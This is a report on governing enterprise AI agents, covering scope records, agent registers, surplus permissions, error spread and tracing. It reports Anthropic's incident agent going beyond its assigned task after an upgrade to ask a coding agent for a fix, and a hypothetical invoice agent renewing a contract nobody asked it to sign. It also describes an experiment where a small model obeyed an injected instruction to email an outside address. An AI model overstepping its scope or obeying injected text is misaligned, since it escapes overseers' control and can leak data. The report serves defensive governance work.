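Users also come to rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider has said it will supply, according to *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable systems. A service level objective is a stated target for how available, fast or accurate a service will be. Without one, users form their own beliefs about how the service will perform. Some rely on it too much, as happened with Chubby, an internal Google service so dependable that the company began taking it offline on purpose. Others avoid a service that would have suited them because they think it is less reliable than it is.

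A pilot comes with no guaranteed level of service, so users can judge the agent only by what they see, which is likely to make it look better than it is. The agent answers quickly while it is lightly used, and the invented team fixes many of its mistakes before anyone else sees them. An analyst who has found the file in place every month will tend to treat it as permanent, even though a process with no fallback stops whenever the agent it needs is unavailable.

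### Anthropic's incident-response agent

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes in detail how an agent that helps Anthropic respond to security incidents began using another agent without being told to. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. An engineer paged at two in the morning normally has to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and keep records while looking for the cause. Anthropic built the incident-response agent on Claude to do much of this.

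The agent had three tools. It could read the company's production logs, which contained no personal information. It could use Slack, the workplace chat service, to open the incident channel and run the process. It could also draft a Google document for the review after the incident.

Anthropic's security staff assessed the agent before accepting the risk. It read only the company's own logs and internal Slack messages, so an outsider had no easy way to feed it hidden instructions. It could write new documents and messages but couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the staff could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel. The company's security monitoring system recorded every action the agent took.

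In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Immediately afterwards, the agent noticed during an incident, for the first time, that it had already found the root cause, in a stack trace (a list of what a program was executing when it failed). In its logged reasoning, it noted that it had finished its assigned task, that the human responder had not arrived, and that it might fix the problem.

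The incident agent had no access to the code. Another Claude-based agent at Anthropic did, and people could reach it through Slack. The incident agent messaged it to ask for a fix. The coding agent submitted one as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval, and a person reviewed the change before pushing it to production.

Anthropic's staff worked this out from the logs afterwards, and they kept the practice. One agent now regularly sends requests to the other as part of finding and fixing the causes of incidents, and people monitor these requests. Clinton adds that it is now normal for agents elsewhere in the company to talk to each other in chat channels.

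Anthropic believes the controls held. The exchange was visible to people in a Slack channel, and the one step that resembled a change to production still needed a human reviewer. Clinton thinks the worst result of the new behaviour would have been an uploaded code change containing a line from the production logs. Clinton concludes that organisations should limit what an agent can access and do rather than rely on the current model being unable to do something, because an agent can gain new abilities while those limits stay the same.

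This convincingly explains why no harm followed, since a reviewer who reads every change before release can catch a bad one regardless of which agent asked for it. But permission reviews before and after the upgrade would have listed the same three tools, even though the incident agent had started using the coding agent in between.

The Slack permission made that possible. The original assessment focused mainly on the risk that Slack messages might leak information. A message can also be a request, and its effects depend on who reads it and what they have access to. To find out what an agent with a chat tool can cause, a reviewer would have to look at the people and agents who act on its messages.

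It is harder to say whether the dependence is unplanned. Anthropic noticed the behaviour, considered the added risk and chose to continue. The invented accounts-payable team has done less. Clinton doesn't say whether anyone has worked out how incident response would work if the coding agent were unavailable. An engineer who usually finds a draft fix waiting may start to expect one, and that expectation could grow for months with no further change to the model or the tools.

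The account comes from one company describing its own product, in an article that recommends related products. The timing supports Clinton's view that the smarter model caused the change, but this was a single deployment, and the change also required an incident whose cause the agent found before any human arrived.

### How the manual method decays

A fallback works only while somebody can still carry it out. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that, over seven years, lost the ability to do work its software handled. The firm discovered this after it had withdrawn the software.

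The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, is based in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 it adopted a program for managing clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years as depreciation. Accounting and tax rules in AccComp's country treat depreciation differently, so an accountant has to track the difference. The program did this automatically and produced finished tax reports. It was conventional software rather than an AI agent, and the accountants found that it worked impeccably.

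Because the program was so reliable, the accountants stopped checking its work and sent its reports to the tax agency unexamined. When the agency had questions, one accountant pasted in the replies that the program suggested. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. AccComp had partly foreseen the problem and had made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and passing the knowledge on. But it only encouraged the others to attend, and never tested what they knew. Two accountants who had joined around the time the program arrived never learned to handle the harder cases.

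In 2015, AccComp's managers replaced several systems with one that had no functions for fixed assets. They didn't fully understand how much the accountants relied on the old fixed-assets program. The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and the designated expert left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had entered the depreciation differences, because the old program had always done it and the accountants hadn't known that the step existed.

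AccComp had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier to correct the accounts. The accountants studied the program's manual and the tax rules to relearn the work, and tried to reconstruct the program's logic from old client files. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. Automation makes a burdensome task easier, so people give it less attention and their skill fades. Doing the task without automation would then be even more burdensome, which makes relying on automation more attractive. Managers contribute to the loop because good results give them no reason to spend money maintaining a skill that nobody seems to need.

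The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people. The researchers had no pre-2008 test of the accountants' skills, and they focused on this problem because interviewees said it had already happened. The study therefore explains how a fallback can disappear, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The effect appears faster in experiments with AI assistants. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants who had AI help and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such research, describes a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Compared with the control group, those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor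 got 48 per cent better practice grades, then scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it.

According to the review, most of this evidence covers individuals over minutes to weeks, and researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations. A drop in performance right after the help ends may also reflect lost motivation or the need to adjust more than lost skill. There is also contrary evidence from one study, in which customer-support staff kept part of their productivity gains when the AI system was down.

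Research on AI that points out possible polyps to doctors during colonoscopies is similarly mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a before-and-after study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they had used AI routinely. This design can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI software, and found no loss of skill. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using the software and 27.2 per cent after. For inexperienced doctors the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but that difference almost disappeared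 when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a moderate change in that group.

The Norwegian doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout and inspected the bowel themselves while the software was running, whereas AccComp's accountants had stopped doing the calculation. That difference probably matters more than whether the software counts as AI. In the invented team, the clerks still open every invoice the agent flags, so they get practice at judging suspected mismatches but none at finding those the agent has missed.

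### How an unchecked error spreads

Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for €1,250 as €12,500 and flags it. A clerk on the team checks the invoice, notices the error and clears the flag in the accounting system. But the wrong figure is already in the shared file. The month-end report adds it to the total in dispute, and a finance manager uses that total to plan the next month's cash. An outside program that rates suppliers lowers this supplier's score. The clerk's correction doesn't reach the file, the report, the manager or the rating program. If the manager doubts the figure and checks the supplier's rating, the low score will seem to confirm it, even though both come from the same misreading.

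Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested what happens when agents share an error. They had cooperating agents, in six different arrangements, answer questions that required facts from several documents, and tested each arrangement with three models from the Qwen family. They inserted factual errors either into the input that the agents shared or into the input of a single agent. Average accuracy across the six arrangements fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

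Part of the gap is expected because a shared error reaches more agents. But an agent can reject or revise a wrong statement, and when only one agent has received the error, the others still have correct information to set against it. When several consumers read the same file, they all share any error in it. Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors were introduced, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the six arrangements when the error was shared.

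In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through groups of agents that reused one another's messages over several rounds. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it. By the end, 82 to 100 per cent of the agents had adopted it, depending on how the researchers had connected them.

Xie and colleagues fitted a model like those epidemiologists use for infections. In each round, an agent may pick up the claim from any agent whose messages it reads, with probability β, and an agent that has adopted the claim may drop it, at a rate δ. A small error tends to grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ reflects how densely the agents are connected. δ covers every way of losing the claim, including self-correction and checks against outside evidence. In the best-fitting version of the model, δ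 was between 0 and 0.025 per round, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

Yu and colleagues found only small losses when one agent received an error, but they measured something different. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that took up the claim, while Yu and colleagues scored the final answer, which can be right even if a false statement passed through several messages on the way. The agents in the Xie study also had repeated chances to pick up the claim from one another. Neither experiment reproduces a company where the consumers of an agent's output are spread across departments and include spreadsheets.

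Putting a person in the chain helps only if that person can check the work. Sánchez describes studies in which doctors became much less accurate when an AI system gave them a wrong suggestion, and wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. Most of these studies were small or not randomised. In the invented example, the clerk caught the €12,500 mistake because the invoice was open on the screen, but the finance manager has only a total and so can't make the same check.

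## Recording the agreed scope and measuring departures from it

An organisation needs a written record of an agent's approved scope to tell whether the agent has outgrown it. One page is usually enough. The best time to write it is before the pilot starts, while the team remembers what it set out to build and nobody outside it depends on the agent yet. Together, these pages form the organisation's register, provided somebody keeps them up to date.

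### What the record should contain

The record first states the agent's purpose in a sentence narrow enough to exclude some tasks. "Flag invoices that do not match a purchase order" is narrow enough, but "support the accounts-payable team" would cover almost anything the agent might later do. The record then names an owner, and preferably a deputy, because people change jobs.

A list of excluded tasks helps with actions that the agent's permissions allow and its purpose might seem to justify. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. Writing "no new contracts" in the record establishes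 in advance that the renewal would be a mistake, but it won't stop the agent, so OpenAI also recommends an independent approval step for such commitments.

The record should list the data the agent may read and each of its permissions, with the account that holds the permission and the reason for it. An administrator who sees only "read delivery records" can't tell whether the agent still needs that access. If the entry also includes "to settle the March dispute", anyone reading it in June can see that the need has probably ended.

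The model version belongs in the record because a new model can change what an agent does even when nothing else has changed, as happened with Anthropic's incident-response agent. This entry will need regular updates. Technology executives surveyed for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) put the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months.

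For each declared consumer, the owner should write down what the consumer takes from the agent, such as a file or a reply to a call, and what the consumer would do if the agent stopped. The fallback entry should name the people who can do the work without the agent and the date they last did it. An end date means the pilot closes unless somebody asks to continue it.

The last entry lists the changes that trigger a new review. OpenAI advises reassessing an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments (the computers and software it runs on) if these could change its impact. A team should add new model versions and new consumers to that list. Both can arrive without giving the agent new access, so a team that watches only for new access could miss them.

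OpenAI also recommends an "expansion gate". Before an agent's reach increases, the team documents how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions require approval. The gate has to cover changes the team didn't ask for. For example, an update may give a read-only connector a write action, which OpenAI advises blocking until the responsible owner has reviewed it.

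Published lists of what to record are mostly shorter than this one. OpenAI's inventory has the owner, the business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. An IBM explainer on the uncontrolled spread of agents lists purpose, owner, data access, model version and operational status. Neither list includes consumers or a fallback. These lists would help a security team work out what damage an agent could do, but not who would have trouble without it.

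OpenAI's inventory covers pilots as well as agents in production. The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends a stricter rule but applies it later: no agent or model should go into production unless it is registered, owned, observable and stoppable. That rule would not apply to an agent that half a department uses but people still call a pilot.

Some teams at Anthropic keep a roster that lists people and agents together, with their roles and responsibilities. They also track which kinds of task an agent has earned autonomy on, adding one kind at a time after repeated successes. This is a good way to fill in the purpose entry, because each added task gets its own line and evidence. But a roster lists only a team's own members, so it would omit the analyst from another team who writes the month-end report in the invented example.

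### The invoice agent at month 0 and month 9

Suppose the accounts-payable team in the invented example had written such a record at the start and the owner had filled in the same form again nine months later.

| Entry (invented example) | Month 0 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Flag invoices that do not match a purchase order | Unchanged |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Unchanged |
| Excluded tasks | Approving or paying invoices; changing anything in the accounting system | Unchanged, but the agent writes notes in the accounting system |
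| Data | Incoming invoices, purchase orders | Also delivery records, supplier contracts and supplier bank details |
| Permissions | Two to read | Five to read, two to write |
| Model version | Version 1 | Version 2, since month 6 |
| Declared consumers | The six members of the team | The team and two outside callers |
| Fallback | Clerks compare invoices with orders by hand | Unchanged, and nobody has tried it since month 0 |
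| End date | End of month 6 | Passed, with no decision to extend |
| Changes that trigger a review | Any new permission, tool, model version or consumer | At least eight such changes, no reviews |

The eight changes are five permissions, one model upgrade and two declared consumers. Not all of them are faults. A reviewer would probably have approved the permission to write to the shared folder and updated the record. The permission to add notes in the accounting system is more serious, because the team had ruled it out. Each note may be harmless, but somebody should remove the permission or change the exclusion.

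The lapsed end date may be the most useful difference in the table. People can spot it without technical knowledge, and noticing it at month 6 would have led someone to check all the other entries.

The entry for consumers is the least reliable. The owner can list only the consumers they know about, so the entry leaves out three outside callers and the month-end report. Completing it requires evidence from outside the form.

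### AgentRiskBOM and the comparison of versions

An organisation with hundreds of agents can't compare pages like these by eye. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes records in a fixed format, which software can compare. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that a company can search when one turns out to be faulty. Such a list may show that an agent includes a browser component, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval.

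An AgentRiskBOM file has ten groups of entries:

- the agent's identity, including its owner, purpose and importance to the business
- the model
- the prompts and the rules for changing them
- the tools, with their permissions and side effects
- memory and data sources
- the software that runs the agent's steps, and its limits
- the agent's level of autonomy, approval steps and emergency stop
- its relations with other agents, such as delegation and shared memory
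- the logs it keeps
- where the file itself came from

The file can store a hash of each prompt, which is a short code computed from the text. The code changes when the prompt does, so a company can detect an edit without disclosing the prompt. Teams can also mark an entry as unknown or not applicable, which Dutta and Moharir consider necessary because few companies would adopt a format that demanded full disclosure.

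None of the ten groups has an entry for consumers, a fallback or an end date. The agent's importance to the business comes closest, but an owner who knows of two outside callers would judge it by those two.

Dutta and Moharir wrote files for 13 documented open-source agents, including AutoGPT and several coding agents. To test the comparison program, they changed each file in up to three randomly chosen ways, such as adding a tool, expanding a permission, raising the agent's autonomy, removing an approval step, turning off logging or switching the model's provider. The program detected all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

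This shows that the program can compare two files properly. The test was fairly easy because the researchers put each change directly into the entries that the program reads. In a company, somebody must first notice that the agent has changed and edit the file, which is harder. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations and doesn't replace monitoring.

For the invented invoice agent, the comparison would catch the new connector if the person who installed it updated the file. It would probably miss the supplier bank details, because the administrator who changed the shared account had no reason to open the invoice agent's file. It would catch an edit to the system prompt, but it would miss a user asking the agent for something new and the month-end script, because neither changes the file.

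For Anthropic's incident-response agent, the comparison would have shown one changed line, the model version. A reviewer could have taken that change as a reason to watch the agent closely for a few weeks.

Dutta and Moharir also computed a risk score from each file, using inputs such as autonomy, the most dangerous tool available and the sensitivity of the data. A second formula ranked the agents in a similar order, but the two formulas put an agent in the same category, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46 per cent of the time. The scores are therefore better for deciding which agents to look at first than for declaring any agent acceptable.

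The agents scored low on whether anyone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Coding agents averaged highest, at 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged lowest, at 21. Many of these agents would leave too little evidence for anyone to check the file against what the agent did.

### Permissions granted, used and needed

An access system can list the permissions an agent holds, and logs can show which of them it has used. Only the record of scope can show which permissions the agent needs, because that depends on the work people have agreed to give it.

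The invented agent has recently used four of its seven permissions. It needs two for its original task, and a third if the organisation accepts the shared file as part of the job. The fourth, which lets it write notes in the accounting system, conflicts with the recorded scope. An administrator who removed the three unused permissions would leave this one in place.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent doesn't need a permission because it hasn't used it recently. Suppose the agent reads supplier contracts on the first day of each quarter to pick up new prices. On 30 September, a report covering the last 90 days would show no use, because the agent last read the contracts 91 days earlier, on 1 July. If an administrator then removed the permission, the job would fail on 1 October.

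A longer look-back period would catch the quarterly job, but not a yearly one here. The invented agent is nine months old, and its usage history can't include a task it hasn't done yet, so somebody has to ask the owner about yearly tasks.

### How CreepScope measures surplus access

An agent can also hold surplus permissions for part of a single task. *CreepScope* measures this by counting, at each step of a task, the permissions that the agent could use but that the step doesn't require. The total over all the steps is the capability-step exposure, written Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|, where Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent could use at step t, Pₜ is the set the step requires, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second".

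Stale exposure is a narrower count, covering only permissions that an earlier step needed but that the current and later steps do not. This is the part that corresponds to privilege creep.

The paper gives the example of a task with three steps: read something, change a configuration and send a message. Each step needs one permission. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, two are surplus at every step, and the exposure is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and keeps it afterwards, the exposure is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires when its step ends, the exposure is 0.

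The stale exposure is 3 under both of the first two policies. The agent has finished reading by the second step and configuring by the third, so the stale count is 0 + 1 + 2 either way. Granting permissions later prevents the agent from getting access too early, but doesn't remove access it no longer needs.

The researchers then applied four policies to 12 workflows involving storage, communication and cloud operations, each with four to seven steps.

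| Policy | Three-step example: exposure | Three-step example: stale | 12 workflows: mean exposure | 12 workflows: mean stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission in the domain, throughout | – | – | 117.33 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 6 | 3 | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 3 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Each permission for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

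Stale exposure is the same under the first three policies, although total exposure differs by a factor of nine. A company could therefore narrow an agent's permissions and sharply reduce total exposure without making any progress on removing permissions after use.

The figures come from workflows the researchers constructed, so they show how the policies work but don't measure how much surplus access real agents have. The last policy scores zero by definition because it relies on an ideal judge that always correctly identifies what the current step needs, and no company has one. The workflows also had no branches, no retries and no permission that the agent needed twice, so they leave out cases like the quarterly contract check.

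A small experiment showed what can happen when an agent keeps access it no longer needs. Qwen2 7B, a small and fairly old model, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After it sent the reply, it received a delivery receipt containing a malicious instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to obey in all 12 runs that included the instruction. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The model completed its proper task every time. The experiment tested only one workflow and one injected instruction, but it illustrates why an expired permission gives protection even after an attacker has fooled the agent.

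For an agent that runs for months, a team could count weeks instead of steps. If the delivery dispute in the invented example ended 20 weeks ago, the permission to read delivery records has added 20 permission-weeks of stale exposure, which an expiry date would have prevented. If the agent has never needed the supplier bank details, its access to them isn't stale in CreepScope's sense, and the remedy is to give the agent its own account with narrower access.

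### Three ways to remove surplus access

Organisations can set an end date on each permission, review all permissions at intervals, or work out afresh what each task needs.

| Method | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring grants | Somebody has to renew each permission that the agent still needs | A permission lapses just before a rare job, or owners renew everything from habit |
| Periodic access reviews | Reviewers have to compare every permission with the agreed scope | Surplus access lasts until the next review, or a reviewer removes something that a rare job needs |
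| Task-based permissions | Engineers have to build and maintain a system that predicts what each task needs | The system withholds a needed permission or grants a surplus one |

OpenAI prefers time-limited grants of access to permanent ones, as does the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance. But an end date works only for access that somebody granted to the agent. In the invented example, the agent inherited its access to the supplier contracts and bank details, so nobody could have set an end date for either.

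A review can find inherited access of this kind if the reviewer looks at everything the agent can reach, not only at what it received directly. Reviews take more time as the number of agents grows. The large companies surveyed by the IBM Institute for Business Value expect to have an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027. If reviewing one agent took an hour, reviewing them all four times a year would take 6,644 hours, or the full-time work of about four people. Reviewers with that much work would be tempted to approve whatever access an agent has used recently and remove the rest, which would cause the quarterly contract check to fail.

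Task-based permissions don't rely on past use. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that reads each task's description before the agent starts and predicts which permissions the agent needs. Each department has a fixed limit on what the system can grant, and a set of rules forbids certain risky combinations.

The test used 600 task descriptions for an imaginary company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on how dangerous it was, so an agent with all 15 scored 31.

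Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, the departmental limits alone cut the points by 27.9 per cent, and adding the predictions brought the cut to 84.4 per cent. However, removing a permission that the task needed also lowers the points. With the predictions alone, 21 per cent of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, and adding the departmental limits raised that to 23 per cent.

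Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that the system should be used to block access in a real company only if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lost a permission they needed and the predictions reached a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that Noyan tested for comparison, withheld a needed permission in 11 per cent of tasks and gave an unneeded one in 42 per cent. At the same settings, the small model gave an unneeded permission in 23 per cent.

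The rules against risky combinations made no difference when the predictions were working. When Noyan removed the predictions to test the rules alone, the rules blocked 31 per cent of the data and analytics department's legitimate tasks. One rule took away web access from anyone who could also read uploaded files. Every department had permission to read uploaded files, so the rule applied even to tasks that didn't involve any.

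The system can run in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, where it lets the task proceed and logs the permissions it would have withheld. A team could run it that way for a few months, including at least one quarter-end, to see what blocking those permissions would have broken. The system would still need protection against attackers, because someone who can alter a task description can get it to grant more access.

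All this would be excessive for the invented invoice agent, because its tasks are nearly identical and a short fixed list of permissions would work as well as a prediction for each invoice. Predictions are more useful for an agent that handles varied requests, because a fixed list would have to include every permission that any of those requests might need.

Whichever method an organisation chooses, it can reduce the harm from removing the wrong permission. The record can state when the agent will next need each rarely used permission. An administrator can warn the owner, suspend access before deleting it, and keep a quick way to restore it. If a job then fails, the team loses about an hour instead of discovering the problem while closing the accounts.

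### How often to check the record

Clinton argues that a risk register reviewed every quarter can't govern systems that change faster than the review can document new risks, and advises automating the work, possibly by giving an agent a part in security reviews. The same objection applies to a register of agents, because a written scope can go out of date on the day of a model upgrade.

The objection is stronger for some agents than for others. Anthropic's incident-response agent behaved differently immediately after its upgrade, so a quarterly review could have come almost three months late. The invented invoice agent gained five permissions in nine months, and nobody held a review in that time. Quarterly reviews would have caught each new permission within three months, a delay that might have been tolerable.

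The organisation can require a review whenever somebody adds a permission, a connector or a new model version. It can also require one for each new consumer, but only if somebody reports them. It would find and record the rest only through a regular check, perhaps monthly for an agent with write access.

IBM describes modern registries in which agents are entered when they are deployed and then update their own status. This keeps the entries current, but if the software overwrites the agreed permissions with the actual ones, the two will always match and nobody will see that the agent has grown. The register needs to keep both. Software can update the description of the agent as it is now, but only people with authority over the agent should be able to change what the organisation has agreed to. Clinton takes a similar view of risk, that only people with the authority to accept it should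 do so.

### How many organisations keep a register

In two surveys, about a fifth of organisations said they had a current register, although neither survey measured exactly this. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026) surveyed 1,006 senior executives and reports that 18 per cent of organisations maintain a current inventory of their AI, and 27 per cent know where their AI is in use. IBM's article on the spread of agents gives 18 per cent as the share with an inventory of AI agents, but the original report refers to AI in general. A company with a good list of its agents and a poor list of its other AI could therefore fall outside the 18 per cent.

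The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21 per cent of organisations had a register of agents that updates in real time and another 32 per cent had records that don't. A further 32 per cent planned to build a register within a year, 8 per cent had none and 9 per cent were unsure. Strata Identity commissioned the survey, which ran in September and October 2025 and had 285 respondents, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*. A register that updates in real time can still omit agents that nobody has entered, so the 21 per cent figure doesn't show how many organisations had a complete register.

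Many organisations also spread their records over several systems. In the same survey, 60 per cent used a custom or standalone database, 42 per cent used the system that manages staff logins, and 34 per cent used an internal list of services. The answers overlap, and an agent may appear in one of these but not the others.

SAP LeanIX (2026) surveyed 228 enterprise architects and technology decision-makers, all from its own customers. Forty-nine per cent had at least partial visibility into the agents in use or the AI features available in their existing software. Forty-eight per cent of the companies had not clearly defined who was responsible for managing agents.

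In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which covers 445 responses, only 15 per cent of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. When an agent has no owner, there is nobody to fill in the rest of its record or to answer questions about a permission that looks unused.

All of these organisations had a commercial interest in the results. IBM sells software for managing agents, Strata sells identity software, and SAP sells AI Agent Hub for discovering and governing agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey on ownership and helped write the questions. Complete registers were uncommon across the surveys, but the results rely on what respondents believed about their own organisations.

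Those beliefs may be too optimistic. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 responses to another survey in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, funded the survey. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents. Yet 82 per cent had discovered at least one agent in the past year that they hadn't known about, and 41 per cent said this had happened more than once.

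## Finding the agent's consumers in logs and traces

Logs can supply many of the consumers that the owner left out of the register, because a program or agent that calls the invoice agent usually leaves a record on at least one of the two systems. The work has six steps:

1. Give every caller its own identity.
2. Log every call to the agent.
3. Pass a request identifier from system to system.
4. Join the records into a dependency graph, a map in which an arrow runs from each consumer to what it uses.
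5. Compare the graph with the consumers in the register.
6. Investigate each difference.

The order is important. If two programs share a login, for instance, the later steps can't reliably tell them apart. The procedure finds only consumers that call the agent or receive messages from it, so it misses those that read its files or work from copied text.

### Caller identities and log entries

OpenAI advises companies to avoid giving agents shared or long-lived credentials, and to keep an agent's identity separate from those of the staff it works for. A large company may need years to do this everywhere, but the owner of one agent can do it for that agent's callers by issuing each a separate key. Anyone who wants a key then has to request it, so the owner can ask what it is for and record the answer in the register.

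The agent's software should take the caller's name from the key rather than from the text of the request, where the caller can write anything. If another agent calls on behalf of a person, the log entry needs both identities.

| Field | Invented example | What it helps the owner find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 06:00:12 | Whether the caller runs on a schedule |
| Caller | Payment scheduler | Which program or agent made the call |
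| On whose behalf | Treasury department | Whom to ask about it |
| Agent and version | Invoice agent, version 2 | Whether use changed after an upgrade |
| Request identifier | A long random code | Which other records belong to the same request |
| Operation | List disputed invoices | What the caller takes from the agent |
| Tools used | Read purchase orders | Which systems the agent relied on to answer |
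| Result | Answered in 4 seconds | Whether the caller got what it asked for |

OpenAI's minimum list also includes approvals, policy decisions and the effect of each action. The list is meant for investigating harmful actions, so it focuses more on what the agent changed, while an owner looking for consumers is more interested in who made each request.

### How a trace is built

The invoice agent's log lists only its direct callers. If a stock-reordering process calls a purchasing agent, which then calls the invoice agent, the log will show the purchasing agent but not the reordering process. To see both, the owner needs a trace, which is a linked record of all the calls made across systems to carry out one request.

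The first system to handle a request creates an identifier for it. Each system records its part of the work as a span, which contains the request's identifier, the span's own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. When one system calls another, it sends the identifiers of the request and its current span, so the next system can record that span as the parent of its own.

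*Trace Context*, from the web standards body W3C, defines a common format for sending these identifiers in a header called traceparent, for example `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`. The four parts are the format version, the identifier of the whole trace, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag. According to the reference site http.dev, a flag of 01 means the caller expects the next system to record its part of the trace.

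In the invented example, a payment scheduler asks the invoice agent for a list of disputed invoices before it pays suppliers. A simplified trace of that request has four spans:

| Span (invented example) | System | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare Tuesday's payments | Payment scheduler | None |
| 2. List disputed invoices | Invoice agent | 1 |
| 3. Use the tool that reads purchase orders | Invoice agent | 2 |
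| 4. Return the purchase orders | Purchase-order system | 3 |

### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces and logs, so tools from different suppliers can read them. Its conventions for AI are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had no official release on 21 August. Field names may change, so a team should note which version it uses.

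An `invoke_agent` span covers a call to an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires it to include the operation and the model provider. Where available, it also includes the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, the conversation, the data source and any error. An `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool and includes the tool's name and type and an identifier for the call, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

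The fields for `invoke_agent` don't include the caller, so a reader has to identify it from the parent span, which exists only if the caller also produces traces. In April 2026, the developer Krishnachaitanyakc proposed a field to show whether another agent had delegated the work, in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*. All other calls would have the value "direct", whether they came from a person, a scheduled job or an ordinary program. The field would make it easier to find agents that use other agents, but it wouldn't name them, so the owner would still need to get the caller's identity from the agent's own log.

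Traces can also break between an agent and its tools. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that the agent and the tool's server produce unconnected traces unless both pass on the W3C identifiers. If the invoice agent offered its checks to others as an MCP tool, an owner with only the server's trace would see that the tool had run but not which agent's work had led to it.

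### The privacy cost of logging prompts

A prompt to the invented invoice agent might contain a supplier's bank details or a clerk's complaint about a colleague. OpenTelemetry tells toolmakers not to capture instructions, messages or outputs by default, and makes recording a tool's inputs and results optional. Teams that want the text can put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere with separate access controls and keep only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data or produce large volumes of data.

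Clinton writes that Anthropic's workplace agent, Claude Cowork, includes prompt content in its OpenTelemetry output by default, while its coding agent, Claude Code, does so only if the customer opts in. A company that turned on Cowork's output just to see which tools its staff used would also start collecting what they typed. Clinton advises settling any privacy questions before turning the output on.

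The caller, time, operation and result of each call are enough to draw the graph of consumers without the text of prompts. If a call is puzzling, the owner can ask whoever runs the calling program.

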